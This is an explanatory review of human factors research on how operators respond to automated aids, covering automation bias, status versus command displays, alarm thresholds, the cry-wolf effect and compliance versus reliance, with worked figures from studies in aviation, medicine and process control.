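# How display design and alert timing affect operators who work with automated aids

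## Aids, alerts and how operator performance is measured

An automated aid detects, diagnoses, recommends or acts on behalf of an operator, who still makes the decision or is at least responsible for it. Examples include cockpit warning panels, collision alarms in cars, and software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. All of them sometimes make errors. How well operators cope depends partly on how often the aid errs and partly on separate design choices: what a message contains, what form it takes, and when it arrives. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined these choices since at least the early 1990s, at first mostly in aviation.

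A flight-simulator experiment from that decade shows why the choices matter. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events.

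Half the students had an aid in the corner of the screen that announced events and gave instructions on what to press, while the other half had only the map and the gauges. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no message, and on six others it gave a directive that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. These students could therefore resolve any doubt about the aid by checking it against the raw data, meaning the underlying readings, which stayed on the screen throughout.

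When the aid gave no message, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave wrong directives, the aided students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65%). Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six, and only one followed none.

An operator makes an error of omission by failing to respond because the aid gave no alert, and an error of commission by following a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Both errors come from automation bias, the habit of using the aid's output in place of one's own checking. A related term, complacency, means poor monitoring of an automated process. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention is central.

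The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Errors of commission and omission were both more common among students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints, and the correlation was stronger for commission (0.66) than for omission (0.44). These correlations come from 39 people who answered the questions afterwards, so they can't establish that the attitude caused the errors.

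The problem affects pilots as well as students. Aviation Today describes a related simulation in which pilots received a false engine-fire message during a flight. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

An aid's accuracy and the combined performance of operator and aid are different measures. The aid in Skitka's study was right on 88 events out of 100, and the students who used it responded correctly to an average of 88.67. They did about as well as the aid, although their instruments showed everything they needed to correct its errors.

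### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silence

A smoke detector can sound or stay silent, whether or not there is a fire, which gives four possible outcomes. An alert during a fire is a hit, and no alert during a fire is a miss. An alert without a fire is a false alarm, and no alert without a fire is a correct silence. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. How much an operator should trust an alert also depends on how rare fires are, so engineers separately report the alert's predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true.

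Researchers distinguish between how operators respond to an aid's alerts and how they respond to its silence. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, takes the distinction from work by Dixon. Compliance means acting as an alert or recommendation directs, while reliance means taking no precaution while the aid is silent. A homeowner complies with a smoke detector by leaving the building when it sounds, and relies on it by going to sleep without checking the stove because it is quiet. Compliance with a false alarm or a wrong recommendation produces an error of commission, and reliance during a miss produces an error of omission. Neither behaviour is a fault in itself, since an operator who never complied or relied would get no use out of the aid.

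The four outcomes fit a simple detector well, but they don't cover all the errors of an aid that also offers a diagnosis. Such an aid can sound an alarm for a real fault but name the wrong cause. The alarm counts as a hit, even though the operator may then make the wrong repair.

### Four stages an aid can support

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

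Parking aids can acquire information, analyze it, choose an action or carry it out. A rear camera acquires information by showing the space behind the car on the dashboard, but the driver still has to judge the distance. Sensors that beep faster as the car nears a wall do some of the analysis. Arrows that direct the driver to turn the wheel left choose the action, and a car that steers itself into the space carries it out.

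Within a stage, an aid can do more or less of the work. A general warning light and an alarm that names the failed part both support analysis, but the alarm leaves the operator less to work out. Later stages also build on earlier ones. A driver who follows the arrows may never judge the distance to the wall, and then has nothing to check the arrows against. This is one reason to expect a wrong command to do more damage than a wrong description, though experiments on this have had mixed results.

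### What experiments measure

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used nearly all of the field's standard measures in one experiment. They had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and send the right repair order. One group of 14 worked without an aid. The second group's aid supplied a diagnosis, the third's supplied a diagnosis and a list of actions, and the fourth's carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. The experimenters had warned everyone to check each diagnosis before acting on it.

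When the aid was right, accuracy was close to 100% in the aided groups, compared with 91% in the unaided group over the same period. All the aided groups were also faster than the students who worked alone. Response time, measured from the alarm to the correct repair order, was about 21 seconds for students with the most automated aid and about 28 seconds for the other aided groups.

Researchers usually measure workload by asking operators to rate it. Manzey and his colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six rating scales, and the ratings fell most in the group with the most automated aid. Performance on other tasks is a less subjective measure, since an aid that frees attention should leave more of it for those tasks. The students also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. The recordings improved immediately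 with the most automated aid, but reaction times to the icon didn't change in any group. In Skitka's simulator, however, the students with an aid followed the target no better than those without one and found the work just as difficult.

To measure how accurate operators are when an aid is wrong, researchers have to introduce an error deliberately. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group accepted the false diagnosis, and the differences between these groups were too small to distinguish from chance. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Each student saw only one false diagnosis, so the percentages represent five to seven people per group and are imprecise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect among professionals. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from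 what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The remaining measure is how much the operator checks the raw data. In the capsule simulation, each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer could log which readings each student opened. While the aid was reliable, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 18 students accepted it, although 11 of them had opened every reading that would have exposed it. Those 11 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log that records only which readings operators opened can therefore overstate how much they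 checked.

### How an average hides the harm

A decent aid is right most of the time, so most trials in a realistic experiment show its benefits. Sorting Skitka's scores by what the aid did on each event makes this easy to see.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
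| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided group's score on the last six events was calculated by subtraction from its total, with a small rounding error. It is full marks because students who never saw a directive had no wrong one to follow. The aided group scored eleven points higher on the ordinary events and more than six points lower on the last six, which left it five points ahead in the total (bottom row). The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, while the total in the NASA report puts them behind. The two results are consistent because they cover different sets of events.

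Whether the aid helps on average also depends on how often it errs. Based on the table, it added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it was wrong. The advantage would therefore disappear once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. This assumes that students would trust a worse aid just as much, which they probably wouldn't. *Automation bias* (Gadala, 2017) points to evidence that people sometimes make fewer correct decisions overall with a tool than without it. An average also gives every event the same weight, so an unreported waypoint counts as much as an engine fire.

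BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for ligament tears on knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias.

A better method is to record the operator's answer before and after the advice. Goddard collected four studies of clinicians that did this and counted "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician had the right answer, consulted the system and switched to a wrong one. These made up 6% to 11% of cases. In one of the four, by Friedman and colleagues, the system led clinicians to a newly correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and to abandon a correct one in 6%. The net gain of 6 percentage points doesn't show that a third of these changes were for the worse.

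Counting wrong answers after wrong advice can overstate the harm if there is no comparison group, because some of those operators would have been wrong anyway. Goddard pooled four controlled experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on checking medication orders. Participants made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases with erroneous computer output and in 172 of 407 cases without it. The pooled estimate is a 26% increase in risk, with a plausible range from 11% to 44%, so the erroneous output did cause harm, but much less than the 231 errors alone would suggest.

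### Which features of the design matter

Skitka tested a simple remedy, an on-screen reminder, in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but it made no detectable difference. Adding a second crew member or telling students that they must check each directive made no detectable difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped somewhat. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on omissions.

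*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) searched 13,821 papers and found 74 relevant studies. They were published between 1993 and 2009 and covered older systems, such as cockpit alerts, electrocardiogram interpreters and early programs for reading mammograms. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) noted that earlier reviews had covered traditional computer aids rather than AI, so it reviewed 35 newer studies.

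Later researchers nevertheless kept returning to the design factors on the older list. In the version in Goddard's thesis, operators were better at judging an imperfect aid when it updated its stated confidence with each piece of advice, when they knew something of its reasoning, and when it described the situation instead of giving a command. Too much detail on the screen made them less cautious. They stayed more watchful when the aid's reliability varied over time than when it was constant. Many of these entries rest on a single experiment, and the studies disagree about the effect of the advice's position. Berner and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. Singh and colleagues moved a monitoring task from the edge of the display to the centre and found that people monitored it no better.

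## Describing the situation or recommending an action

When ice forms on an aircraft approaching a runway, the pilot has to notice the problem, work out where the ice is, choose a response and carry it out. An aid that detects ice can take over different parts of this work. A status display shows which surface has iced over and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display shows what to do with the controls.

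The location of the ice matters because the right responses are nearly opposite, and a pilot who mistakes one condition for the other makes things worse. Ice on the wings can make them stall, or lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can stall the tail and pitch the nose down, and then the pilot has to pull the nose up.

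A pilot whose status display reads "tailplane" still has to remember what tailplane ice does and how to respond. This takes time, but it also gives the pilot a reason to compare the message with other evidence. Tail ice tends to shake the control column, while wing ice shakes the whole airframe, so a pilot thinking about the tail may notice that the shaking is in the wrong place. A pilot who obeys a command to pull back can skip that thinking, which saves time if the command is right. But if the command is wrong, the pilot makes the wrong move sooner and misses the step that might have revealed the mistake.

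However, a status display may protect operators no better than a command display if they have learned one fixed response to each diagnosis, because they may treat the name of a fault as an order. The advantage of a status display should therefore depend on how much operators must think to choose an action once they have the diagnosis.

### The icing experiment

Sarter and Schroeder compared the two displays in a simulator study published in 2001. The study was part of a larger project to build an aid that would measure how ice was changing an aircraft's handling (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*). Researchers on the project also surveyed 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, and they only look if they already suspect ice.

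The experimenters randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display of the ice's location, and one had a command display of the appropriate response. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had no ice. The aid's information was accurate 70% of the time. The experimenters also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

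Without an aid, the stall rate was 30%. It fell to 18% when the aid was accurate and rose to 89% when it was inaccurate. These rates combine the status and command groups. If three messages in ten were wrong, the overall stall rate would be about 39%, so on this measure the pilots would have been better off without the aid. With about one wrong message in six, the stall rate would have been the same as without the aid, assuming that pilots trusted it to the same degree. That is close to the one in five calculated from Skitka's figures for students.

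Both displays improved performance when they were accurate but reduced it below the unaided level when they were inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm with the command display. It also did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar, presumably because a pilot who doesn't know how a condition should feel has little to check the message against. Manzey and colleagues, summarising the experiment, attribute the harm mainly to pilots who followed the aid although the movements they could feel contradicted it.

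Descriptions of the command display differ. Bragg and colleagues report that it gave pilots the appropriate response, whereas the status display gave them the location. Manzey and colleagues report that the command display gave both the icing condition and the recommendation. If Manzey and colleagues are right, the command group had all the information the status group had and still suffered more from the errors. That would mean that the recommendation itself caused the additional harm, and that showing the diagnosis beside a command isn't enough to make pilots use it.

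### Comparisons in other tasks

In a 1990 aircraft-identification experiment, Crocoll and Coury gave each participant status information about each aircraft, a recommendation, or both. All three helped when they were correct. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered least among participants who received only status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported a similar pattern in 2007 for simulated military command decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the study compared an aid that only supplied information with three that supported the decision to different extents. All four aids improved decisions when accurate and worsened them when inaccurate. Decision accuracy fell most with an aid that recommended a single best option.

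Some differences between status and command displays are unrelated to errors. When an aircraft is too far left, the pointer on a status indicator moves left, and the pilot has to steer away from it. On a command indicator, the pointer moves right, and the pilot follows it. In *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (1992), participants performed a flight-control task while responding to one to four indicators in one of these formats. The status format had an advantage when participants had to report the indicator's state aloud, but neither format did better when they had to correct the state by hand.

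Commands had no advantage in the manual task, even though they remove a mental step. Apparently that step takes little effort when the correction is a simple movement. The 1992 results also suggest that keeping the relation between indicators and controls consistent may matter more than choosing the most natural relation for each indicator. Adding a command indicator to a panel of status indicators could therefore create a difficulty, even if the command indicator works well alone.

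### An experiment in which recommendations did no extra harm

Manzey and colleagues made the same comparison in their space-capsule experiment, with aids that offered a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a list of actions, or the whole repair. Six of 14 students accepted the false diagnosis when the aid offered only a diagnosis, seven when it added a list of actions, and five when it offered the whole repair. The experimenters had expected more students to accept it as the aid took over more of the work.

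The design of the task probably explains some of this. Each fault had its own repair order, which the student picked from a menu, so a student who believed the diagnosis had almost nothing left to decide. The error was also in the diagnosis, which all three aids displayed. In the icing study, the pilot had to work out a manoeuvre from the location of the ice under time pressure, so leaving that step to the pilot could make a difference. Error rates in this simulation also vary widely. In two earlier studies of a similar aid, 21% and 75% of participants made the corresponding error, so a gap of one or two students is very weak evidence of a difference between the aids.

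Students with the most automated aid did check it less thoroughly on the hardest faults. The readings alone couldn't separate two possible causes of these faults, so students had to operate a control and watch what happened. Those with the most automated aid skipped this test more often than the others. They were also the only group that never had to operate the controls during a repair. For most faults, they opened as many of the necessary readings as anyone else.

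Students with the most automated aid gained the most while it worked. During faults, oxygen stayed outside its target range for an average of 103 seconds with that aid, against 143 seconds with the diagnosis alone and 138 with the list of actions. In a final block without any aids, every group diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Students who had received only a diagnosis or a list of actions had also become considerably better at keeping oxygen in range, but those whose aid had done the work for them had become slightly worse.

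In this experiment, students measurably lost skill when the aid acted for them, but not when it recommended an action they still had to carry out.

### Where performance starts to fall

Onnasch and colleagues, among them Manzey and Wickens, published a meta-analysis in 2014 of 18 experiments, including the icing and capsule studies. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid has a higher degree if it does more of the work within a stage or extends to a later stage, so an aid that recommends an action ranks above one that only diagnoses.

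The experiments measured different things, from decision accuracy to how long oxygen stayed out of range. The team therefore ranked the aids within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means performance always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means no relation.

As automation increased, operators performed better in routine operation (0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse when they had to work manually after the aid had broken down (−0.34 across nine). Their ratings of their workload fell somewhat (−0.24), and so did their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening (−0.29).

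To find where the fall begins, they looked separately at six experiments whose aids moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In these experiments, the score for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the score for manual performance after a breakdown dropped to −0.90. They concluded that the damage is most likely once the aid starts choosing actions. Their explanation is that operators who choose actions themselves keep the understanding they need if the aid stops.

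The figure of −0.90 is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments have a score for manual performance after a breakdown. These are the capsule experiment (−0.82) and a 2011 study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (−1), both from the same Berlin group. In the capsule experiment, performance fell with the aid that carried out the repair, while students with a list of recommended actions did as well as those with a diagnosis. The drop therefore came one stage later than the meta-analysis places it.

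A wrong recommendation also differs from a breakdown because the aid still appears to be working, so the operator has to notice the error. After a breakdown, the operator knows the aid has failed and has to remember how to do the work. The meta-analysis counted errors of commission under situation awareness, where the relation was weaker, and used the icing experiment only in its score for routine performance. The evidence that wrong commands do more harm than wrong descriptions therefore still comes mainly from the individual experiments with pilots, aircraft identification and military decisions.

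More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because complex technologies differ from simple ones in kind and behave in ways that aren't apparent from their parts. They would rather base design principles on observations in complex settings. Their objection has some force for control room design, since students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments.

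### When a command is the better choice

Bragg and colleagues, who studied icing, suggest that a command may be preferable when the pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if it risks a wrong action in some cases. They favour a status display when the pilot has more time, or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But urgent problems in a cockpit often have severe consequences too, and the choice then depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong.

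TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, shows why some tasks need commands. It tracks nearby aircraft and first alerts the crew to traffic that may become a threat. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. The crew has seconds to respond and may not be able to see the other aircraft. If two crews had only a display of each other's position, both could decide to climb. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft move apart.

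A command saves these seconds only if it is complete. Until version 7.1 of the system, one advisory used the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell the pilot to reduce the rate of climb or descent. The phrase gave neither the direction of the change nor the target rate. As with a status display, the pilot had to read the permitted rate from an instrument and work out which way to move the controls. A climbing pilot who heard "adjust" could get this wrong and climb faster.

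After TCAS II version 7.0 came into use in Europe in 2000, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, analysed recorded and reported events. It found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots responded incorrectly to the "adjust" advisory. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's briefing for pilots, *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), gives unintentional incorrect responses as the reason. Pilots now promptly reduce their vertical speed to zero instead of waiting for the next standard altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration as calling this the only significant change for pilots in the new version.

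The new words gave every pilot the same target and removed the need to work out a direction, but later monitoring in core European airspace found that some pilots overreacted to "Level off" instead of bringing the aircraft into level flight. The display may have added to the confusion because it permitted a shallow climb or descent, while the instruction was to keep vertical speed as close to zero as possible. The size of the original problem is also hard to judge, because 23 errors a year could be a high or a low rate depending on how many of these advisories pilots received.

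Even a clear command can become wrong after the aid issues it. The other aircraft may lack TCAS, or its crew may manoeuvre against their own advisory, so that both aircraft climb or descend together. Version 7.1 therefore also improved the logic TCAS uses to reverse a command. The designers kept using commands and tried to make them right more often, which is reasonable when the crew has no time to check them.

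### Showing the limits of what is possible

Route planning usually allows more time, so a designer can help the operator choose an action without recommending one. Ecological interface design makes the limits on the operator's actions visible. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared such a display with one that gave advice.

Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator between waypoints while avoiding bad weather and watching a limited fuel reserve. A plain map showed their position, the waypoints and the weather. The advisory display added the shortest safe route with no more than one turn. The constraint display instead highlighted every place where a single turn would lead safely to the next waypoint, with ellipses showing how much distance each turn would add. The pilot then chose where to turn.

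The researchers included two situations that the software could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two weather areas and required two turns, so the advisory display suggested a safe but longer route. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map, but the software did not account for it and suggested a route straight through it. Each pilot faced both situations with each display. The table gives the number of pilots, out of eight, who chose the best route.

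| Situation | Plain map | Advisory display | Constraint display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter route through a gap | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New weather area | 6 | 4 | 7 |

With so few pilots, only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. That difference is still striking because the advisory display included everything on the plain map. All eight pilots found the gap when they had to plan for themselves, but six of them missed it when the aid suggested a route that looked good enough.

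In the second situation, the pilots could see without checking a hidden reading that the suggested route crossed bad weather. Half still flew round on the side the aid had suggested, adding a detour past the new obstacle. Friesen and colleagues think the visible route primed these pilots to repair the faulty plan instead of starting again. If so, a wrong recommendation can affect a decision even after the operator has recognised the error, and a reminder to verify it would not solve the problem.

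These choices also affected fuel. The analysis of fuel estimates covers seven pilots because one had trouble with the controls. With the advisory display, three of the seven wrongly judged that they had enough fuel to reach the next waypoint after the new weather area appeared. All three had taken the longer route. One pilot made this mistake with the constraint display, and none did with the plain map.

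The advice helped pilots plan their fuel when the software's assumptions held. On the course without the unexpected weather, pilots using the advisory display never wrongly expected their fuel to last to the end. They made this mistake in four of 14 estimates with the plain map and five of 14 with the constraint display.

The pilots preferred the advisory display and rated it highly even for situations with additional bad weather, where its route was visibly wrong. Their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ reliably between the displays. Friesen and colleagues point out that pilots can't report information they failed to notice, so a pilot who has missed a better route may feel fully informed. The ratings may also have reflected convenience more than the quality of the decisions.

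The constraint display avoided the harm that came with advice, but it didn't clearly improve on the plain map. Pilots liked the idea but found the display difficult to learn, and some said it took a lot of work to use correctly. Some pilots tried turning points on both sides of an obstacle, while others never set one and looked only at the extra distances. More training or a simpler drawing might have changed the result.

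## False alarms, missed events and graded alerts

The designer of an automated aid has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. For example, an engine monitor might alert the operator whenever vibration exceeds a threshold the designer has chosen. Some healthy engines vibrate more than engines that are starting to fail, so every threshold produces some errors.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this problem, describes a detector by its sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the readings separate real events from everything else, and the criterion is the alert threshold the designer sets. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, while a better sensor can reduce both.

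Designers usually choose a low alert threshold because they expect a miss to have worse consequences than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that, as a result, well over half of the alarms can be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks, and 100 of them involve a real event. Its hit rate is 95%, so it gives an alert for 95 of the 100 events. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it also gives an alert in 5% of the 9,900 checks where nothing is wrong.

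| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, so the predictive value is 16%. Silence is far more reliable, because 9,405 of the 9,410 silent checks are correct. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) use the same rates for an imaginary airport scanner. An officer who knows the scanner is "95% accurate" could easily assume that 95% of its alarms are real.

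The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

predictive value = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the share of all checks that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. With the numbers above, this gives 0.0095 / 0.059, or 16%. If 10% of checks involved a real event, 68% of the same detector's alerts would be true. With a base rate of 0.1%, only 2% would be. When a maintenance crew prevents more failures, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false, even though the detector hasn't changed.

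### Splitting one alert into two levels

Suppose the designer of this detector raises the threshold so that 70 of the 100 real events and 99 of the other checks exceed it. The predictive value rises to 41%, but misses rise from five to 30.

A likelihood alarm uses both thresholds. It shows a red alert for readings above the higher threshold and an amber alert for readings between the two. The detector finds the same 95 events, but the operator now has some idea of which alerts are real.

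| Alert | True | False | Share true | Checks needed per real event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 95 | 495 | 16% | 6.2 |
| Red | 70 | 99 | 41% | 2.4 |
| Amber | 25 | 396 | 6% | 16.8 |

An operator who has time for only 169 checks can spend them all on the red alerts and find 70 events. With a single-level alert, the operator would find about 27 with the same number of checks. The operator can then check the amber alerts during a quiet period, or watch whether the readings get worse.

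The levels also help an operator who has to act on the alert alone. Suppose that an unnecessary shutdown costs one unit, a missed failure costs ten, and a necessary shutdown costs nothing extra. Shutting down at every single-level alert costs 545 units in total, including 50 for the five failures that trigger no alert. Shutting down at red and carrying on at amber costs 399. But if a missed failure cost 20 units, the operator should shut down at amber too, so the levels wouldn't change the decision.

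The gain depends on operators treating amber alerts as less urgent without ignoring them altogether. If operators never look at amber alerts, they miss 25 events that the detector found.

### When operators ignore alarms

False alarms and misses affect operators in different ways. After many false alarms, operators respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Researchers call this drop in compliance the cry-wolf effect and distinguish it from the weaker response that repetition alone can cause. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

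Misses lower reliance, because operators start watching the raw data while the aid is silent. In a study by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, 65 students monitored engine gauges during a simulated flight while doing two other tasks. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures, and all four did better on the gauges than a fifth group with no alarm. However, students with the least reliable alarm had to put more attention into monitoring and did relatively worse on another task.

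*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) is the fullest study of the cry-wolf effect. It reports four experiments with 256 students, each of whom played an operator in a chemical plant. About six containers of product arrived per minute, and a red or green light showed whether the alarm system had classified each one as faulty. The student could send the container for rework or let it pass, while also calculating orders for chemicals. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student had missed a fault or reworked a good container.

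In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of good ones. The experimenters changed only the share of containers that were faulty, so how often an alarm was right varied widely across the five groups. After a practice session, they told the students how often the alarms were right.

| Faulty containers | Red lights that were true | Green lights that were correct |
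|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

In the first experiment, students had no way to check a container. When 10% of alarms were true, students responded to only about 16% of alarms in the second half of the session. When 70% or 90% were true, they responded to almost all. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and the other three responded to nearly all.

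Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to earn points because students had no evidence to tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, a student who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. A student who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Many people still match their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. Most of the students with mixed responses responded to more alarms than matching would predict. Schuler points out that this group could also include students who responded at first and later ignored every alarm (*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, University of Michigan dissertation, 2024).

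Ignoring alarms also left more time for the orders, and students in those three groups completed more of them. In a real plant, ignoring alarms could be disastrous, because a missed fault can cost far more than reworking a good container.

In the second experiment, 80 new students could open an image that showed with certainty whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their work on the orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Among the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the session, and checking was by far the most common response.

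Students made the right decision after 98% of alarms when only one alarm in ten was true, but after 87% when nine in ten were true, because those with the better alarms often obeyed them without checking. The extra checks left less time for the orders, and students in the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The students seemed to dislike letting a faulty container pass more than reworking a good one, although both errors lost them the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were true, they often accepted the one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, but when only 10% were true, they rarely accepted the same risk of letting a faulty one pass.

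The third experiment increased the time for a check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task in the fourth experiment reduced it more. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that a moderate workload and raw data that are easy to check can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect. If operators can't check an alarm and missing a real event would have very serious consequences, they recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm, as pilots do with TCAS advisories. Checking may help less outside the laboratory, where raw data can be ambiguous and a check can take much longer than 14 seconds.

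### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Meyer argued that compliance (the response to an alert) and reliance (the response to silence) are separate and have separate causes. The operator needs to know how often alerts are true when an alert is on, and how often silence is correct when it is off. A rational operator would therefore let false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. If real operators behave this way, a designer who accepts more false alarms may reduce compliance but won't damage operators' trust in the aid's silence.

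Schuler describes two experiments with conflicting results on this. In 2006, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly simulated missions while watching for system failures with an aid that made either false alarms or misses. False alarms mainly hurt the monitoring and misses mainly hurt the other tasks, roughly as Meyer's theory predicts. A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses, both 60% reliable. Misses lowered only reliance, but false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. Participants with the false-alarm aid did worse at a tracking task than participants with no aid.

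Each aid in the 2007 experiment made only one kind of error, but most real aids produce both false alarms and misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler therefore repeated the comparison with aids that made both errors. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for the number 3. Before each grid appeared, a red or green cue indicated whether it contained a 3.

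For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, while green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. For the other two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, and red cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. To measure compliance and reliance, the experimenters compared how readily students reported a target with each cue and without any cue.

Meyer's data supported only half of his theory. Students complied with red cues to about the same extent whether their green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But students whose red cues were right only 75% of the time didn't rely on green cues at all, even though those were right 90% of the time.

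People may be more afraid of misses than of false alarms, so any doubt about the aid makes them reluctant to trust it when it doesn't raise an alarm. The result can't be explained simply by false alarms being easier to notice, because both cues were visible in this experiment and students learned after each answer whether it was correct.

Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this second explanation by changing how dangerous the task seemed. They gave 72 students a similar search task and let them give up two points for another look. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and half believed they were sorting two types of tissue. With an aid prone to false alarms, students in the cancer version frequently looked again after both kinds of cue, while those in the tissue version did so much less often. The perceived danger made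 no clear difference with the other two aids, which the researchers hadn't expected.

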